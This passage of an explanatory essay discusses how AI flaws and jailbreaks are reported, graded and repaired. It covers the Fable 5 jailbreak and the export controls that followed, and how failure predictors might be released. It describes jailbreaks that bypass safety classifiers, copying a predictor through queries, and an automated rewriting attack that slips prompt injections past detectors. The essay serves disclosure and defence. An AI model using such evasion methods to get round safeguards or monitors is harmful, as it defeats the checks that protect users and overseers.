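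It can also be hard to tell whether a repair has worked. A model might get 40% of exchanges wrong before retraining and 5% afterwards, and somebody has to decide whether 5% is good enough. Users of a commercial model often can't see which version they are using, so they may not know whether the developer has changed anything. A flaw that disappears from one version can return in the next. Cattell and colleagues therefore want vendors to keep the examples from every accepted report and test later versions on them.

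A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and add a filter. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block harmful requests or replies. Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". A wider margin stops more attacks but also blocks more honest users. The shop could similarly block every message that mentions an exchange, but customers with faulty replacement kettles would then get no help.

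A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can't recall or repair copies that people have already downloaded. It can release a repaired version, but an attacker can keep the old one and run it without the developer's filters. An embargo on a flaw in such a model can still give companies that use it time to switch or add their own checks, but it can't end with a repair that reaches every copy.

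### What counts as a reportable flaw

A failure predictor describes patterns, such as a high error rate on one kind of message. People can report these patterns only if the reporting process counts them as flaws.

Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Under their proposal, the vendor would state the intent and scope in a model card, a public document describing the model's purpose and known limits. A person reporting a flaw would send the vendor inputs and the outputs that the model should not have produced, and the vendor would check these examples against the card. If the vendor rejected the report, the person could appeal to an independent panel, which could look at the vendor's confidential data.

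Under this proposal, a pattern of failures can be a flaw, but a single mistake usually isn't one unless it is very serious. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss an occasional email, so a report of one missed email is of little use, but a report of an easy way to get past the filter is valuable.

Suppose the card for the shop's assistant includes a promise of correct decisions on at least 95% of returns of each kind. One mishandled kettle return wouldn't break that promise, but 40 errors in 100 randomly chosen exchanges would.

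The word "randomly" is a problem for anyone using a predictor. A predictor deliberately picks out likely failures, and the vendor may reject a report whose examples are a biased sample. In the earlier worked example, the assistant failed on 5% of the 1,000 flagged messages but on only 1% of all 10,000. If the developer had promised an error rate below 2%, the flagged messages would wrongly suggest that it had broken its promise. A better report would name the kind of message the predictor flags and give the error rate on a random sample of that kind.

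The vendor also writes the card, and can use it to exclude problems that it can't or won't fix in the next year. Cattell and colleagues limit this power with a rule that if enough people use a general-purpose model for something, failures in that use become reportable, even if the vendor never planned for it.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal by 34 authors that relies less on the vendor. Under the proposal, a researcher would fill in a standard report that names the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies it violates. For flaws in a model's outputs, the report should also state how often relevant prompts produce the bad outputs. An error rate on exchanges would fit this form well.

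The report would go to a new Disclosure Coordination Center, because a flaw in one system is often present in others. The centre would pass it to the affected developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and to the public after a delay. Under the same proposal, developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. The proposal notes that terms of service may forbid automatic data collection. Somebody who sends a model thousands of test questions to train an assessor could easily break such a term.

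*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) presented a working tool based on these ideas. It defines a flaw as any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. Reporters can submit anything from a possible hazard to an incident that has already hurt someone. They must complete six fields and can complete up to 30, including one for statistical measurements. They can therefore report a pattern of failures without having to show how common it is.

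The tool's main advantage is that users can send one report to many recipients, chosen from dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases. Without it, reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). At its release in July, however, the demo could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

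Longpre and colleagues also surveyed 12 reporting systems. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw.

A collection of unrepaired flaws would be a target for attackers. FLARE-AI, a tool for reporting flaws in AI systems, reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally, although every recipient still has a copy. Its developers haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

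### What developers accept in practice

Developers' actual rules are much narrower than these proposals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) described them in August in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, whose jailbreak test found nothing for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By August, somebody had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests. The table summarises Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account of where an outsider can report a jailbreak.

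| Developer | Route for an outsider | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (cyberattacks) | Open programme for Fable 5 | No payment and no secrecy agreement; the researcher agrees the timing of publication with Anthropic |
| Anthropic (weapons) | Bounty programme for accepted researchers | Secrecy agreement, even after a repair |
| OpenAI (weapons) | Bounty programme for accepted researchers | Secrecy agreement on prompts, outputs and findings |
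| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No guarantee of action |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Email address | No guarantee of a reply |
| Meta | Disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks | None |

A bounty programme pays people for the flaws they find, and it can put defenders well ahead of attackers. In one round, Anthropic invited researchers to attack classifiers it had not yet released, so it could fix the problems they found before any attacker had access.

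The secrecy agreements are more controversial. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that the agreements, unlike software embargoes, have no end date, though they accept that publishing a jailbreak before the flaw is repaired could cause serious harm. It is also unclear whether a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company may warn another whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's open programme explicitly allows this. Anthropic kept the stricter terms for weapons, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it made the open programme less restrictive because of government pressure over Fable 5's cyber capabilities.

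Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong way to handle jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the reporting tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. When they tried Google's tools, they could complain about a particular response but could not describe the jailbreak method behind it, and they received no acknowledgement after using the feedback button.

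Both sides have a point, since blocking one class of attack is easier than making a model robust against attacks generally. But slow progress on robustness is no reason to refuse a report that could lead to a quick block. Longpre and colleagues found that Google's bounty programme does cover three of the four categories of prompt attack that it defines.

Having an address for reports doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. Gleave's organisation has contacts at many developers, and they do listen to its reports, but he and Barton-Cooper say that the companies dispute how serious the findings are and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards.

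They suggest that fear of lawsuits may be one reason for xAI's silence, though they have no direct evidence of this. The motive is plausible, because if a company records a risk and then fails to fix it, people harmed by its model could use the record to show negligence.

### The Fable 5 episode

In June 2026, a jailbreak report led the US government to impose controls that took a leading AI model offline.

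On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

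Amazon took its concerns to the government. On the afternoon of 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A formal letter followed at 5:21 p.m. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access the models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

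Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would comply but disagreed with the decision. It called the jailbreak narrow and said the vulnerabilities were minor, already known and within reach of other public models. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt the release of new leading models.

Officials and Anthropic disagreed about what had happened and how dangerous the jailbreak was. White House adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026). A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had received no details and never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous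 capabilities.

Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse its decision (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). One signatory, Katie Moussouris, designs vulnerability disclosure programmes and had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She argued in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the behaviour was ordinary defensive work, because people who fix bugs have to find them first, and that Anthropic could not meaningfully remove it without making the model worse for defenders.

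Showing that a jailbreak adds risk requires comparing it with what attackers could do using other models. Anthropic later made this comparison and found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no new capability.

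This is the best public evidence on severity, but it comes from the company with the most to lose. The government also ran tests but did not publish results that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's. Moussouris acknowledged that most of the people who signed the letter had not read Amazon's report.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and changed its safeguards. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency judged the initial changes inadequate, a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic then made further changes. Its new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to a Reuters report by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman.

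Anthropic admits that the repair, a new classifier, flags more harmless requests during routine coding, though it hasn't said how many more. Moussouris complained in July about "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders. The benefit may also be small, because Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which was able to find the same vulnerabilities in the company's own tests.

### Grading severity

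In June, there was no agreed scale for deciding whether a jailbreak was an emergency. Anthropic has since published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

The think tank Center for a New American Security proposed similar criteria in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), while Fable 5 was still offline.

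| What an assessor would judge | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many harmful tasks it works for | Breadth | Universality |
| How much effort an attack takes once someone has the method | Ease of weaponization | No separate criterion |
| How easily other people can get the method | Discoverability | Diffusion |
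| Whether it works in long conversations and agent tasks | No separate criterion | Depth |

On Anthropic's scale, the assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. An assessor can raise the final level but never lower it. One reason to raise it is that the developer has no way to fix the problem soon.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, even though the model would be doing the same thing, because attackers can now find the flaw with any security scanner.

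Amazon's jailbreak would probably rate as CJS-0 or CJS-1, but this is an inference from Anthropic's account of its own tests. Having to rely on that account shows the difficulty with letting companies grade flaws in their own systems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale, but they want developers to publish their grading rules and let researchers appeal to an independent expert.

The scale also gives a reason to be careful with failure predictors. A technique can score zero for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, but it gets the maximum score once it is public. A published predictor that led people to a jailbreak would therefore raise that jailbreak's severity rating, even if its other scores stayed the same. A predictor of exam errors would have no such effect if those errors gave attackers no new capability. The scale covers only cyberattacks, so it would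 not help the shop grade its refund problem.

CNAS also recommends a permanent government process. CAISI and the National Security Agency would meet developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. They would also receive jailbreak reports, reproduce the attacks, try them on other companies' models, grade them and decide what to make public. Depending on the grade, the response would range from fixing one jailbreak to restricting or cutting off access to the model.

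Such a process might have settled the dispute over Fable 5 sooner, because testing other models would have been a routine step. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that the June decision had not gone through interagency review and did not have to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

### How long repairs take

No known source gives systematic figures on how long AI developers take to fix reported flaws, and only scattered cases are available. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to publish repair times for each model.

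Fable 5 is the best-documented case. Eighteen days passed between the directive and the lifting of controls. This is only a rough estimate of repair time, because it includes negotiations and government testing but excludes any time Anthropic had before the directive. The case was also unusual because the company's leading product was offline and several agencies were involved. By contrast, Barton-Cooper had received only an automated reply from xAI when he wrote about his report ten months later.

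Finding a jailbreak can be much faster than fixing one. Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to CNAS. They also developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. These testers are experts, and most attackers would probably take longer. But if a capable attacker needs days and a determined developer needs weeks to fix the flaw, the attacker could well finish first when both start from the same public information.

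Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram already trains members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons and attacks.

For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It gives no deadline for completing a repair. The 30-day and 45-day limits in its disclosure policy apply to flaws it finds in other people's software, and Anthropic says the policy does not generally cover reports about its own systems.

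### Reporting what a predictor shows

Researchers usually report one flaw at a time to one vendor, a procedure poorly suited to failure predictors. In a hypothetical case, a researcher has a predictor for eight models from five companies. It flags 1,000 inputs per model, of which 50 cause failures. The researcher has to run all 8,000 inputs to identify the 400 failures, and then has to report them.

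Sending 400 separate reports would overwhelm the companies, as AI-generated bug reports have overwhelmed some software projects. Sorting the failures by cause would make more sense. If six weaknesses accounted for all the failures, the researcher could write six reports, each with an error rate and a list of the affected models. FLARE-AI could route these reports to all five companies once its connections work. However, some current bounty agreements might bar a researcher who submitted the findings to one company from telling the other four or publishing the predictor later.

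The companies would also finish their repairs at different times. A software embargo can end when the vendor releases a patch, but here one company might add a filter within a week while another never replied. Waiting for every company would let the slowest one decide when the public found out, while publishing after the first repair would let attackers use the predictor against the other four. A fixed deadline for all five would stop one company from holding up publication, but users of the slowest company's models would risk being attacked before it made a repair.

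A list of failures may not be enough for a lasting repair, because a model trained on the listed inputs can still fail on similar ones. A developer who has the predictor itself could generate a new list after each repair and check whether the weakness remains. The people responsible for the systems it describes therefore need the predictor most, whatever the researcher decides to tell the public.

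Those people include deployers as well as developers. The shop could act long before the developer had retrained the model, but only if somebody told it, and the researcher with 400 failures might never have heard of the shop. Longpre and Appel would have their proposed centre notify app makers too, but they point out that companies often build models into products without the public knowing, which makes it hard to list everyone who needs a warning.

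## Ways to release failure predictors and results

A researcher who has given a failure predictor to the people who can repair the system still has to decide what to release to everyone else. There are at least seven options between full publication and secrecy, and each weakens one premise of the argument for withholding.

| Arrangement | What outsiders get | Premise it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Method only | Instructions for training a predictor | Attackers learn more than from cheap probing |
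| Summary results | Error rates for each kind of task | Attackers learn more than from cheap probing |
| Hidden test items | Scores and some sample items | Attackers learn more than from cheap probing |
| Developers first | Everything, after a repair or a deadline | Attackers act before the repair |
| Verified researchers | Everything, but only for approved people | Attackers gain more than defenders |
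| Queries only | A risk score for each input they send | Attackers learn more than from cheap probing |
| Retired models | Everything about models no longer on offer | The material fits the system under attack |

None of these arrangements makes a failure less useful to an attacker. The researcher has to judge how useful the failures are by examining them, and their usefulness can differ between two predictors for the same system.

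### Releasing less detail

If a team publishes only its method, an attacker has to collect test results and train a predictor himself. That is a small obstacle when suitable results are public or easy to produce. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) built a predictor of safeguard failures from five responses to each of 5,694 prompts in a public safety test. They then ran every prompt another 150 times. Of the prompts that had seemed safe in the first five tries, 16% produced at least one unsafe response from Alibaba's small Qwen 2.5 7B model. Among the tenth that the predictor ranked riskiest, 41% did, which is 2.54 times the average rate. With Google's Gemma 3n E4B, the riskiest tenth had 1.87 times the average rate.

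Withholding the trained predictor would have made little difference, because a much simpler rule did almost as well. The rule scores a prompt by how many of the 20 most similar prompts had already failed. The tenth of prompts it scored as riskiest failed at 2.31 times the average rate for Qwen and 1.82 times for Gemma. However, both models are small and open, and the AI judge that graded the responses agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample.

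For some jailbreaks, an attacker could even skip the testing. Stanford AIMS's *JailbreakBench*, a page in a public measurement database, has graded responses from ten systems under five jailbreak methods. Anyone could train a predictor on them, although it would work best on those ten systems.

A published method is less useful to outsiders when the predictor needs data they can't get. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes simple predictors that use a model's internal activations from before it answers a mathematics or coding problem. Outsiders can't build these predictors for closed models because they can't access the activations.

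A method-only release mainly disadvantages people without test results of their own. A large developer can use its existing results to train a predictor, while a small one has to pay for the tests first. Auditors can't check the accuracy of a predictor they never see. Broadwater and Broadwater hope that companies will use such predictions as "reliability maps" to decide where to test more or add controls. A company without test results couldn't do this with the method alone.

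An attacker learns less from summary results. A ranking of models by the cost of jailbreaking them, such as the one in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, helps him choose which model to attack but not what to send it. Auditors lose the most when only summaries are released, because they can't check whether an average hides unequal treatment, such as the face classifier's errors on darker-skinned women. A summary can also be detailed enough to help an attacker. If the shop reported 60% accuracy on returns of replacement items, a fraudster would know to try those returns first.

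### Hiding the test items

MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI tests, uses both public and hidden prompts in its AILuminate safety benchmark. The benchmark covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime and self-harm. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons split them into a public practice test and a hidden official test. MLCommons says each test has about 12,000 prompts per language.

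MLCommons says it publishes some prompts to provide transparency and help developers improve their systems, and hides others to help prevent overfitting, which means tuning a system to the test. These reasons concern developers who want a high score, not attackers. The split would probably do little to stop an attacker from building a predictor, because the public prompts come from the same pool as the hidden ones. The attacker could collect a system's responses to 12,000 public prompts and train the predictor on them.

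Hidden items can also leak. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that a tester has to send a commercial model every question in full, so the provider could log the questions and later train on them. They still favour hidden items, partly because models seem to memorise public ones. For example, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming problems from one website but none of ten recent ones.

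Truong and colleagues worry mainly that secrecy makes tests harder to trust. Outsiders can't reproduce a result from a hidden test, and a company that sells evaluations might shape its test to favour paying clients. The researchers therefore want testers to hide the questions and answers but publish what the test measures and the evidence that it does so. Auditors could then question the design, but they still couldn't find a faulty item like those in MMLU. Small developers can practise on AILuminate's open prompts, but they have to go through MLCommons for an official result they can publish.

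*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google pilot that addresses the leak by testing a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a sealed computing environment. Google can't see the evaluator's prompts, and the evaluator can't see the model's weights. The partners include Singapore's AI Safety Institute and MLCommons.

Hiding test items from a developer protects the test as a measure of the system, but the developer needs to know what failed in order to repair it and prevent attacks. An evaluator that finds a serious weakness using hidden items still has to decide how much to tell Google.

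### Choosing who gets the material, and when

A team can give its failure predictor and results to developers first and publish them later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, which makes a head start valuable. But the companies told first are usually the large ones. A small developer whose model has the same weakness may learn of it on the day of publication, along with attackers. Users and auditors also have to wait, and may rely on a faulty system in the meantime.

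The length of the delay should depend on how long the developer needs to fix the weaknesses, but existing proposals don't always take this into account. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* accepts an embargo and gives "one evaluation cycle" as an example. That length suits the embargo's purpose, which is to keep test questions fresh, but it is unrelated to repair time. A partial repair may not be enough, because in the worked example of the fraudster's search, the predictor stayed useful until the developer had repaired nearly all the flagged failures.

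OpenEval also accepts hold-outs, items that evaluators keep back for periodic retesting, and verified access for material that evaluators can't release publicly. Researchers would register and agree to terms on permitted uses, sharing and reporting, and evaluators could check their identity or affiliation where necessary. OpenEval supports these safeguards for reasons other than misuse, but verified access could also keep a sensitive predictor from most attackers while letting auditors work with it.

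Checking affiliations would exclude some useful people. Keita Broadwater is an independent researcher and Akin Broadwater's listed affiliation is a secondary school, so a rule requiring a university or company post might have excluded both. Small developers could also struggle to qualify, and ordinary users would have no access. Verified access fails if one approved person leaks the file, or if one trains a predictor on the results and publishes it. The terms would have to cover such predictors as well as the original data.

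Another option is to publish only after the developer has retired the model. Users then learn about its weaknesses when they no longer need to know, and auditors learn nothing about the systems now in use. Waiting for retirement also gives little protection when a model's weights are downloadable, because a small company may keep running its copy for years afterward. The successor may also share some of the weaknesses, as the late 2025 agent competition showed. Before publishing, a team can test its old predictor on the new model and wait if it still predicts failures well.

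### Allowing queries but not downloads

A team can also keep its predictor on its own server and let people send inputs to it. The team can then limit the number of queries, record who sends them and withdraw access, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the predictor. AILuminate has a similar arrangement for the software that judges whether a response is unsafe. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, developers can run an open-source judge on their own computers but can only reach the private one online.

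The limit has to be low to matter. In the same worked example, the predictor flags one message in ten, and one flagged message in 20 gets an undeserved refund. A fraudster would need to test 200 messages on average to find one that works, which would take two days at a limit of 100 queries a day. Under the same limit, a shop that wanted to screen 1,000 real messages a day could screen only 100 of them.

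An attacker might also use a predictor's answers to build a copy of it, then query the copy without limits. In 2016, Florian Tramèr and others closely copied simple models with a moderate number of queries, as *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) recounts. The services they studied made copying easier by returning confidence values as well as answers, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026).

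A small calculation shows why confidence values matter. Suppose the predictor is a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability p of failure:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + w19·x19 + c

With ADeLe's 19 numbers as the features x, the predictor has 20 unknowns, the 19 weights w and the constant c. If the server returns exact probabilities, 20 well-chosen inputs give 20 equations, and solving them reveals the whole predictor. If it returns only "low" or "high", each answer contains far less information, so copying the predictor takes many more queries. But honest users also lose the probabilities, which the shop needs to estimate how many errors to expect.

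More complicated predictors are harder to copy exactly. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of model-copying attacks, a copy can match a decision tree on ordinary inputs and still miss branches that those inputs never reach. Missing branches would matter less to a fraudster, who needs only one message that works, than to an auditor looking for rare failures.

Copying is also difficult to detect. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of copying a language model from its answers, mostly with 1,000 queries each. Two detectors recognised a method that generates its own distinctive questions, but they largely couldn't distinguish natural-looking questions from ordinary use. Defences that altered the answers hindered only some of the copying methods. Some copies got worse when the number of queries rose from 1,000 to 10,000.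 The experiments didn't include failure predictors, which are probably easier to copy than whole language models because their task is much simpler.

With restricted queries, the shop would also have to send its customers' messages to the team's server, which creates a privacy problem. It would lose its screening if the team stopped paying for the server. Auditors could measure the predictor's accuracy but couldn't examine how it works.

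### Two papers that explained their choices

Two papers from 2026 gave reasons for what they released. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) studied world models, which predict what an AI agent's action will do before the agent carries it out. An agent that trusts a wrong prediction might run a harmful command. The study tested two world models on 700 short computer scripts in seven categories. The better model predicted the exact output of 48% of the scripts overall but only 5% in its worst category, where the output depended on things like the state of a network.

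Imgrund and colleagues published the scripts and the tools that generated them, but no complete attacks on an agent. They argued that an attacker would still have to find a suitable failure and build an attack on a particular system. They also knew of no publicly available agent that relied on world models and so could be attacked this way.

The absence of a target is the stronger of these reasons, but it will no longer hold if companies start selling such agents. The researchers say some of the flaws are fundamental; for example, no model can predict the running time of every program. The published scripts, which nobody can recall, may therefore describe weaknesses in future products. The argument that attackers still have work to do is weaker because a free language model wrote all the scripts, which the researchers say shows how easy an attack would be.

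Publishing early still seems right in this case. Designers can set time limits and treat the predictions as untrustworthy before any customer depends on them, which is much easier than changing a finished product. However, withholding the complete attacks prevents readers from checking how often a wrong prediction would lead to real harm.

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, faced a harder decision, because the systems were already public. Biswas tested three detectors from two vendors that screen text for prompt injections, the hidden instructions that can take over an AI agent. A detector estimates the probability p that a text contains an attack, and lets the text through if p is below a threshold t. Biswas measured how confident the detectors were about the attacks they missed:

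S = average of (1 − p) over the missed attacks

S was at least 0.99 wherever there were enough misses to measure it, while the share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. Biswas acknowledges that S is high partly by construction. Every missed attack has p below t, so S can't be lower than 1 − t, and the highest threshold was 0.028. However, missed attacks usually scored well below even these thresholds.

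Biswas published the code and data without telling the vendors first. Biswas's reasons are that the detectors were public, that earlier research had already discussed such weaknesses, and that an attacker could rediscover the main evasion with modest effort. But defenders had no standard way to measure confident misses. Biswas describes the release as an evaluation tool, not an attack toolkit, although the paper includes full instructions for an automated attack that rewrites injections to get past the detectors.

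The results support the claim that the attack adds little. Rewriting the injections raised the share that one detector missed from 59% to 99%, but it also stopped many of them from working. Only 15% to 17% of the rewritten injections both passed a detector and succeeded against a small target model, compared with 23% to 29% of the original injections against the same model in the main test. The comparison is rough because the two sets of injections differ, but an attacker would apparently have done at least as well without the rewriting.

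Easy rediscovery is a reason to publish soon, but vendors should still hear first. They could have used even a week's notice to warn customers or start retraining. A long embargo would have been hard to justify, because the vendors had no quick fix. Even after Biswas reset the detectors' thresholds for documents with hidden injections, the detectors missed at least 68% of those attacks. Meanwhile, companies that use the detectors could act on the paper at once by no longer treating a low score as proof that a text is safe.

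### Two predictors for one system

Suppose a university team has two predictors for the shop's assistant. One predicts wrong refund decisions, which are ordinary errors. The other predicts which messages will get the assistant to reveal another customer's address, which is a safeguard failure. (All the figures are invented.)

The team should first run the refund predictor on messages that did and didn't reveal an address, to check whether it gives away anything about the safeguard. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that an attacker could learn almost nothing from the published refund predictor about how to get addresses. With an AUROC of 0.8, the team would have to treat both predictors as sensitive.

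Say the result is 0.5. Each day the assistant wrongly approves 10 refunds and wrongly refuses 40. A fraudster can exploit the wrong approvals, but they cost the shop money, so it has good reason to send the affected messages to its staff that same evening. The wrong refusals save the shop money, so it may not correct them quickly. Customers would benefit from knowing when to ask for a human. If the team kept the predictor secret for 30 days and the shop did nothing about the refusals, up to 1,200 customers could lose refunds they were owed.

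The team should therefore tell the shop, give it a few days to deal with the wrong approvals, and then publish the refund predictor. It should hold back the part about refusals until then too, because the same confusion over dates may cause both kinds of error, and that part could then lead a fraudster to the approvals.

The address predictor needs more caution because the shop can recover a mistaken refund but can't undo giving a customer's address to a stalker. Customers couldn't use the predictor to protect themselves, so they lose little if the team delays releasing it. A lasting fix depends on the model's developer and may take weeks, and other shops that use the same model may have the same weakness.

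The team could give this predictor to the shop and the developer, let approved auditors query it, and tell the public only how often the assistant reveals addresses. It could publish the predictor once a retest showed that flagged messages were no more likely than others to elicit addresses, both at the shop and on the developer's model. If the developer did not reply by a fixed deadline, the team could name the product and the type of weakness so that other shops could protect themselves, while still keeping the predictor private.

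The shop might also be able to fix the problem more quickly by cutting the assistant's access to other customers' addresses. No message could then extract them, so the predictor would be harmless at that shop. The team would still have to consider the other shops before publishing.
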